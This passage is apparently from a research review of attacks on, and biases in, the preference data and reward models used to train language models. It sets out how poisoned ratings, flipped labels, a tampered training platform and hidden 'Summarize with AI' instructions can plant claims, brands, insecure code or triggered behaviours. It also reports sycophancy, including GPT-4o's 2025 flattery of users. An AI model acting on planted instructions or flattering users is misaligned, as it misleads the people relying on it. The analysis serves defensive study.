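A separate reward model would also distinguish them, if it had learned to penalise neutral answers in general. PPO and Best-of-N training use the reward model to score whatever the policy writes, including answers that appear in no preference pair. The policy in outcome A would keep getting low scores for its other neutral answers, so it would have to change them. This difference can arise even though training with and without a separate reward model has the same optimum in theory, because a dataset with one pair per prompt leaves most possible answers uncompared.

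Outcomes like A occur in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers in its test set fell after DPO. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), some of that probability may go to answers outside the pair, especially ones that were already likely. For a prompt about AI, those would mostly be ordinary neutral answers.

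Similarity between the two answers in a pair may make this worse. When the answers share most of their wording, the updates that raise the probability of one and lower that of the other largely cancel. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites controlled experiments in which training on pairs that differed by only a few edits could make the chosen answer less probable. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests another possible cause, which is that effects can carry over between answers with similar meanings. The pairs about AI differed mainly in stance, so both explanations might apply. Contrastive pairs that isolate the attacker's chosen sentiment helped Baumgärtner and colleagues train a reward model, but they could hinder DPO.

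Part of the gap may come from memorisation rather than from DPO's loss. The ranking figures come from the poisoned training pairs, whereas the success rates come from new prompts, so the models may have memorised which answers to favour without learning a general rule. Measuring the ranking on new pairs would separate the two explanations, but the appendix doesn't report this. Each model also had only one run, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be weak evidence of a difference between Pythia and Qwen.

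The PoisonBench results show that DPO can change what a model writes. Those attacks used fewer poisoned pairs and often made the entity appear in most triggered answers. They only had to add a name, which takes a word or two, while a negative stance has to shape more of the answer. Their rejected answers were also the dataset's originals, not near-copies of the chosen ones. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

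A strong effect on generated answers does not require a trigger either. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. They made imperceptible changes to the images in some training pairs and left the prompts, answers and labels correct. One attack aimed to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in unaltered photographs. With 2% of the data poisoned, their attacks had success rates of up to 98%. They had access to the initial model and used its gradients to design the changes, so that training on the poisoned pairs would favour the wrong answer on the target images. The BenchDoor experiment instead used ordinary written pairs and relied on the model to generalise from them during DPO.

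DPO can change which brands a model favours even without poisoned data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* compared the brand models usually name in a category, such as Nike for running shoes, with the one they usually pick when asked for a recommendation, such as Brooks. In three open training pipelines, DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand relative to the better-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons. In one pipeline, where GPT-4o had rated the answers, DPO moved the model's picks about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends.

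The largest shift, 24 points, was in OLMo 3 7B's probabilities when it had to choose from a fixed list. The model's own written recommendations changed only at the next stage, reinforcement learning.

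## Poisoning through user ratings and training platforms

Most of the attackers discussed so far could add preference pairs to a dataset or change labels throughout it, which few people can do. But anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's answers, and some providers train on those ratings. OpenAI says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Users sometimes reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively to jailbroken answers, meaning answers that the model's safety training should have prevented. Whoever maintains the software that trains reward models has far more access than a user, because every preference pair passes through that software.

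### An attacker who can only prompt and rate

To teach a model a false claim through ratings, a user has to get the model to make the claim and then upvote it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether this could change how the model answers other people after its next round of training.

They mainly used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need pairs. Each rated answer has its own loss,

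$$L = 1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r(x,y)-z_0]\big), \qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $f$ is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from its starting point. An upvote makes an answer more probable and a downvote makes it less probable. As in DPO, the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, so there is no separate reward model.

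An attacker's upvotes have the most effect on an answer that the model already gives about half the time. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the model gives the attacker's answer with probability $p$. If $p$ is tiny, the attacker almost never sees that answer to upvote it, and if $p$ is close to 1, upvotes can hardly make it more probable. Let a single adjustable number $s$ set the probability through $p=\sigma(s)$. At the start of training, an upvote changes $s$ in proportion to $1-p$, and the attacker can give one with probability $p$. The expected change in $s$ per prompt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=1/2$ and is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.01$. Also downvoting the other answer whenever it appears doubles the expected change but leaves the peak at one half.

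Hillel and colleagues also say that their attack selects prompts for which the implicit reward $r$ starts near zero. But $r$ starts at exactly zero for every answer, because the policy and the reference model start out identical, so its starting value can't make some prompts better than others.

An attacker can bring the probability of their chosen answer close to one half with a prompt that asks the model to pick randomly between two answers. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, 68%. Even at 68%, the push is 87% of its maximum. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model follows such prompts and did not retrain it.

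Other users won't phrase their questions this way, so the behavior the model learns from an odd prompt has to carry over to ordinary ones. In one version of the attack, the odd prompt also contained the ordinary question, to help the model connect the two.

### Choosing a false statement and writing one

The main runs used 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Hillel and colleagues planted claims about invented animals, false news about companies and the economy, and Python code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. The table shows how often the retrained model chose or wrote the attacker's version.

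| Planted content | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | from 5% to 51%, or 65% with the ordinary question included | no effect at ordinary volumes |
| False market news | from 34% to 81% | no effect at ordinary volumes |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions about animals had two options, so random guessing would score 50%. A rise from 5% to 51% means that the model went from nearly always rejecting the false statement to choosing it about half the time. That is a large change for 200 ratings, but the model was still far from choosing the falsehood reliably. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60%, so it had not simply lost its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

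The invented animals and the false news did not appear in open-ended answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model produced planted claims in 16% of its answers. A provider is unlikely to train on data in which one attacker supplied half of the ratings.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that introducing a new concept is harder than strengthening something the model already does. Their comparison run suggests that the prompts used in training are another obstacle. When they wrote the poisoned examples directly, as someone with access to the dataset could, 200 examples out of 2,000 were enough for the model to give the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. KTO can evidently teach the model a new claim if the training examples contain the plain question. With ratings alone, the claim seems to stay tied to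 the odd prompt that produced it.

The insecure code did carry over, and a brand name might be closer to that code than to an invented animal, since both are short additions to an answer the model would have written anyway. But a model has already learned the insecure setting as a standard way to make a request work, whereas a soft drink has no place in most answers. Hillel and colleagues did not try to promote a brand. Their nearest test to a smear was a false news item saying that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17, and the false news failed in open-ended answers.

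Hillel and colleagues also simulated the attacker, using a script to assemble the prompts, answers and ratings without a live service. A real provider might limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, or discard conversations in which the user dictates the possible answers. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. They also did not train a separate reward model on the ratings, so the experiments don't show whether a reward model would learn the attacker's preference or how much of it a policy would inherit.

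### The same attack with DPO

Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, using 2,000 examples and the same 10% poison rate. They report that the model selected poisoned multiple-choice answers "in 11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning" and included poisoned content in 5% of open-ended answers. They consider these effects comparable to KTO's and conclude that the vulnerability does not depend on the loss function.

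The multiple-choice results don't support this conclusion. The wording could mean that the model chose the false statement 11% of the time, or that the rate rose by 11 percentage points, to about 16%. KTO reached 51% and 65%. The open-ended results are closer, but only because neither method had much effect at this volume.

The result doesn't show that DPO is safe either. Hillel and colleagues kept the training settings as close as they could to those of the KTO runs, and these may suit DPO poorly. The effect of DPO attacks also varied greatly between models in PoisonBench, so a weak result on a single model is little evidence about DPO in general.

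### Counting poisoned examples

For the false market news, Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. In the main run, 200 poisoned examples made up 10% of the training set, and the model chose the false statement 81% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, which is half as many and about a tenth of the poison rate, the model still chose it 73% of the time.

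They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings push in unrelated directions and cancel little of that effect. The toy model gives the same result for a rare feature such as a brand name.

The evidence comes from an easy test. The model picked one of two statements, and it already chose the false one a third of the time before the attack. A rule about the number of poisoned examples also doesn't mean that a small number is enough. In open-ended answers, 2,000 were too few to plant the same kind of news.

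Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model, and Hillel and colleagues cite this as a reason to take the threat more seriously. Souly and colleagues studied pretraining from scratch, continued pretraining of a partly trained model, and supervised fine-tuning. None of these involves ratings, preference pairs or a reward model, and every attack in the study used a trigger.

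In the most relevant experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those without it. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. But the added clean examples were all harmless instructions, and the number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data barely dilute an attack, without testing the effect of adding more clean examples related to the targeted behaviour.

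Length varies in nearly every preference pair, so the clean data contain many examples that bear on it. When Wang and colleagues flipped about 3,300 labels in favour of longer answers, the answers did not get longer, even though this was 13 times the 250 documents that were enough in pretraining. The absolute number of poisoned examples is therefore a reasonable guide for a name that hardly appears in the clean data, but a poor one for a feature as common as length.

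The attack also depends on how many poisoned examples reach the training run, which can be far fewer than the attacker submits. Suppose a provider collects a million ratings and trains on a random 10,000 of them. An attacker who submitted 100 poisoned ratings would get one into the training set on average, and would need to submit 10,000 to get 100 in. When a provider samples its data this way, the share of poisoned ratings in the full collection determines how many are used in training.

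The effect may also fade. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean data, which slowly weakened the behavior. They did not test whether their attacks persist through realistic post-training. A provider that keeps retraining on new ratings might likewise remove a planted preference unless the attacker keeps submitting ratings.

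*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) is more reassuring, describing RLHF as relatively robust because a successful attack had to poison at least 5% of the data, which may be impractical. In HH-RLHF, that would be about 8,000 of the 160,800 pairs. But the paper's example is an attack that changes labels so that a model helps build bombs. Such answers are harder to reinforce than mentions of common brands because a safety-trained policy writes them far more rarely, so the 5% figure may not apply to promotion.

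### A compromised training platform

Many developers train reward models with ready-made software. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, cite more than eight million downloads for TRL, a popular open-source library. They consider an attacker who publishes a malicious training platform or tampers with an existing one. A classifier in the platform checks whether the developer's preference pairs concern a topic the attacker cares about. If they do, the platform flips the labels on some or all of those pairs before it trains the reward model. The platform works normally for any other topic, so most developers would have no reason to suspect it.

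In their experiment, a developer wants to reduce hate speech. The researchers took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, 25% of which the classifier marked as containing hate speech, and flipped between a quarter and all of the marked pairs. This changed about 6% to 25% of the whole dataset, or roughly 390 to 1,550 pairs.

| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of all pairs flipped | Accuracy, DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy, GPT-2 reward model |
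|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Poisoning reduced accuracy on ordinary test pairs by at most seven points. A developer who never saw the accuracy without poisoning could easily attribute an accuracy of 59% to a small model and a small dataset.

Entezami and Naseh also found that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores than the clean ones to texts related to hate speech, and they infer that these models would encourage such texts. This is weak evidence, because one of two separately trained reward models can score every answer higher by the same amount while both rank the answers the same way. Comparing each model's scores for hateful and harmless answers to the same prompts would have been more informative.

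They then trained three GPT-2 models, with 117 to 762 million parameters, against the reward models using PPO. A clean reward model scored the resulting answers, and the scores were generally lower when the policy had trained on poisoned rewards. This comparison is fairer because a single model did all the scoring. But the pattern was not the same for every policy, and they did not count how many answers contained hate speech. The models are also very small by current standards.

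They mention bias for or against brands as a possible use of the attack but did not test it. Label flipping alone would be a clumsy way to promote a brand. For example, a platform that wanted to promote Tesla would find only about 50 pairs in HH-RLHF worth flipping.

A platform that controls the training code could go further. It could insert new pairs, or add a bonus to the reward whenever an answer names the brand, in which case the poison rate would no longer matter. It could also corrupt the fine-tuning data in the same run, and so poison both of the stages that Sanderson and colleagues had to poison for their attack through PPO to work. Comparing the uploaded data with the data the platform trained on would expose flipped labels and inserted pairs, but not a bonus in the code.

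### Rewards that nobody votes on

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO (group relative policy optimization), another reinforcement-learning method, out of their experiments. They argue that it is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a rule scores each one, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Training then favours the answers that score above the rest of the group. This process uses no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt.

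They allow for one exception, an attack by Nikolay Blagoev and colleagues on decentralized training, in which untrusted computers write some of the answers.

The argument is sound for rewards that come from a rule, but the protection comes from the rule and has nothing to do with GRPO. In its standard form, GRPO takes the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for a group of $G$ answers and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

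which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer. Nothing in the formula depends on where the rewards come from. If a poisoned reward model supplies them, GRPO passes its bias on as PPO would.

Dividing by the standard deviation can even magnify a small bias. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one names a brand and a poisoned reward model gives that answer a bonus of $w$. The mean is $w/8$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{7}/8$, so the answer with the brand gets $A=\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, whatever the size of $w$, because $w$ cancels out. Real answers differ in quality, so the size of the bonus does matter in practice, but the bias would have the most influence on prompts where the answers are hard to tell apart.

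*CleanRM* (2026) shows that developers do run GRPO on learned rewards. It reports that reward models trained on noisy preference labels gave inflated scores to answers that complied with jailbreak prompts, and that GRPO carried this error into the policy. Policies trained with the paper's own noise-resistant reward model refused the same requests. The evidence for these results is selected examples from policies based on Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B, and the label noise was not a targeted attack.

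Rules also cover only some tasks. A program can run code or check a number, but it can't check whether a recommendation for running shoes is good advice. Vendors would most want to be mentioned in answers to requests for advice, and for these developers need a learned reward model, a language model as judge, or users' ratings. A rule also wouldn't remove a habit the model learned in earlier training. For example, a program that checks only the final number gives a correct solution the same reward whether or not it mentions Coca Cola.

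### Looking for a real case

A brief news search found no confirmed case of someone poisoning preference data to promote a product, person or opinion. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because providers rarely publish the ratings they train on, and an outsider who noticed a model favouring a brand could not easily trace the preference to its source.

Companies do try to influence chatbots by other means. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with the instructions already in the prompt, and the assistant may store them in its memory. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating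 Chatbot Recommendations* (2026), the prompts were found over 60 days, and the companies were legitimate businesses that could create the buttons with ready-made tools. The instructions affect only the assistant of the person who clicked, because they change its memory and not the model itself.

Others plant material on the web for chatbots to find when they search. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide companies spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers for this purpose. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Marketers also worry that competitors could use this tactic against them. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, one agency head describes how a company could fund forum posts and reviews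 that make a rival look worse.

Companies clearly have a motive for promotional poisoning, and they act on it when they have easy ways to do so. Posts and memory prompts can work as soon as a chatbot reads them. Someone who poisons ratings has to wait for the next training run without knowing whether the provider will use the ratings, which may partly explain why no case of it has come to light.

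Manipulated votes could poison preference data by accident. SHP, one of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, takes its preference labels from Reddit votes. If a company buys upvotes for posts that praise its product, a developer who later builds a similar dataset from that forum would collect pairs in which praise for the product is labeled as preferred, even if the company only wanted to influence search results.

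## Length, flattery and political slant in unpoisoned reward models

Unpoisoned preference data can bias a reward model too. Reward models trained on ordinary ratings have favoured longer answers, answers that agree with the user, and left-leaning political statements.

### How a mild taste for longer answers becomes a shortcut

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from length alone. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions. Stack ranks technical answers from Stack Exchange by upvotes. RLCD contains better and worse replies that a language model was instructed to write.

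| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Mean answer length after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

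For the last row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training. The 2% is less certain than it looks, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bins held many answers from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, features other than length still accounted for only 15% of the gain on WebGPT and 19% on RLCD.

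Answer length grew by 130% on WebGPT, 27% on Stack (where answers were already close to the length limit) and 59% on RLCD. RankPoison's 36% increase falls within this range, although its baseline was a policy already trained with PPO with clean labels.

The raters' preference for length was much milder than the effect in these results. In the toy model, a feature that wins 55.7% of pairs gets a weight of only 0.23. But the reward model adds that weight every time, so if two answers are otherwise equal, it always scores the longer one higher, whereas a rater picks the longer one 56% of the time. PPO trains on the scores, so lengthening any answer raises its reward.

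The influence of length also depends on what else the reward model has learned. The WebGPT model ranked 61.5% of test pairs correctly, not much better than the 55.7% from always choosing the longer answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so length accounted for about half of their variation. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models stayed close to undecided on most of them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the models ranked confidently and correctly, and usually the shorter one in pairs they ranked confidently but incorrectly. The researchers conclude that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs may have had an outsized influence.

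They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting ones 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. The simulated annotators may be biased toward long answers, but that can't fully explain these results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy also produced longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, and won only 48% and 52% of comparisons there.

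### Padding and useful length

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so a correlation with length doesn't prove that a reward model is wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate padding with counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then shorten the result again, so that both answers were rewrites. They gave 100 pairs to four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a widely used public preference dataset.

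The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while a majority of three human annotators preferred it 33.7% of the time. People may choose longer answers in ordinary data because they contain more information, but the reward models seem to have learned to reward length itself.

The newest reward models may have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a current benchmark. For each school maths problem in a set, they produced an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignored padding would rank the padded answer above the incorrect one as often as it ranked the unpadded correct answer above it.

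The oldest of the five, a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project, usually picked the correct answer when it was padded but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models had more trouble with the padded answer, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length.

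Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised padding, still tended to give longer answers higher scores on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27. Both results can hold if longer answers in that benchmark tend to contain more content. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length was only about 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with eight answers per prompt. The prompts and models differ, but the bias seems to have shrunk a lot since 2023.

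### Corrections, and what they disturb

To reduce length bias, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often for every size of length gap. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the labels.

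Bharadwaj and colleagues used pair injection to reduce reward models' preference for padded answers. They took pairs from the training data, had GPT-4o pad the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the original chosen answer beat the padded one. This lowered the preference for padding by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 30). The fine-tuning used only these pairs, so the result is weak evidence of what 1,000 pairs would do inside a full dataset. The two answers in each pair also differed in quality, so the pairs gave the reward models a weaker signal against padding.

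Fein and colleagues edited the reward model directly. They averaged its internal representations of padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct ones, and scaled the difference to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly stands for padding. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every answer:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

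Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

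Hedging takes words, which may be part of the reason. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers an answer's score by 0.4 points. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including this one, already preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The penalty was also severe, since a 4-point lead wins about 98% of comparisons. A milder penalty might do less harm.

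Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. Most corrections look successful on a fixed set of answers, but a policy trained on the corrected scores writes new answers. They prove that no score computed on the fixed set can show whether the bias was removed or moved, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known. They recommend checking the answers that at least two policies produce under the corrected reward, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

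### Flattery and other matters of tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues built the same kind of counterfactual pairs for list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The models preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and vague answers about 61% of the time.

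In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. As with length, if a reward model gives even a small bonus for one of these features, it will score the answer with that feature higher whenever the two answers are otherwise equal. A model that favors such answers more often than people did therefore doesn't necessarily give too large a bonus.

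People preferred the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. But three general-purpose language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Developers who use such judges to label preference pairs could train a reward model to favor flattery more than it would if people labeled them.

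The human votes are noisy, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a split one, and report averages of 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people voting at random would average 75%, or slightly less if some chose a tie. The overall human rates are still informative, particularly the 33.7% for length, but a reward model's disagreement with the majority on a particular pair means little.

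Fein and colleagues tested a more harmful kind of agreement. They picked questions each reward model could answer correctly, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the reward model scored the suggestion highest. Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
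| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best of these models dropped its original top-ranked answer on about a quarter of the questions. The three Skywork models were trained the same way, so their underlying language models account for much of the difference between 24% and 43%. Removing a single direction from the representation could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

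A policy will inherit this bias if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrective ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a mathematical analysis that reaches this condition, and it follows from the optimal solution in the first section. If the starting policy agrees with the user with probability $p$, then a slight weakening of a very strong penalty changes that probability at the rate

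$$\frac{d\Pr(\text{agree})}{d(1/\beta)} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the last two terms are the average scores of agreeing and corrective answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) estimates this gap by scoring 64 answers of each kind per prompt. It also compares the highest-scoring answers of each kind, which matter more when a developer picks the best of many.

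Written instructions to the labeller may not prevent a bias toward sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), language models chose between answers under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen's choices and negative for those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. This reward model adds up weighted scores for named qualities, so a developer can see a weight with the wrong sign and change it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the effect of users saying they liked or disliked the text under review.

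### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

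The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

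A new signal could do this without being the largest one. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the user ratings add two. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total weight, flattery still lowers the answer's score by 0.25 points. If they make up 40%, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, and training starts to reinforce it.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared much of the bias of the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

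By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good.

OpenAI gave no figure in either post for how much more often the model flattered users, and it published no separate test of the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the change came from ratings. But ordinary users who like agreement can push a model in the same direction without coordinating, much as Hillel and colleagues' poisoned ratings did.

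### Political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favour one side in politics. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, similar in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data, including the DeBERTa model above, all gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but they also had different training data.

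They then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of everyday, scientific and encyclopaedic facts and three sizes of Pythia, an open language model. They removed the little political content they found in the data, but the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

A regression shows how the political lean varies by topic. Each number in the table is the overall effect plus the topic's own effect. A positive number means the left-leaning statement scores higher.

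| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 points | 0.07 points |
| Labour unions | 0.67 points | 0.23 points |
| Immigration | 0.35 points | 0.10 points |
| Death penalty | 0.48 points | −0.15 points |
| Taxation | −0.13 points | −0.03 points |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 1.37 points higher than another would be preferred about 80% of the time, and one that scores 0.07 points higher about 52%. These percentages are rough because each point difference is an average over models whose scores may not be on the same scale. They suggest that ordinary reward models can lean substantially on some topics, while the truth-trained ones lean slightly but consistently. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned models preferred the attacker's chosen sentiment in about 92% of pairs, a stronger preference than any in the table.

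It is unclear why the truth-trained models lean left. Fulay and colleagues tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style by training a simple model that sees only short sequences of words. Its lean matched that of the larger models on the dataset written by language models, but not on the other three. Some left-leaning statements, such as those about climate change, may also agree better with established facts, which would lead a model trained for truth to prefer them. That would not explain the left-leaning preference on labour unions. Pythia could also have picked up a lean from its original training text.

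### Preferences that come from the base model

Bias in a reward model can come from pretraining as well as from preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-word answer in its vocabulary to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and those built on Gemma to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

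The averages lay about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40–0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a random score from one family would exceed one from the other about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models averaged five about communion and none about agency. The Llama models averaged 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

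Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before either model is turned into a reward model. The difference persisted when they trained reward models on both with identical preference data and settings, and across different amounts and sources of data. They infer that policies trained against these reward models would differ too, but how the reward models rank single words is only indirect evidence of this. Checking the preference pairs for bias would not reveal such a preference, because it need not appear in any of them.

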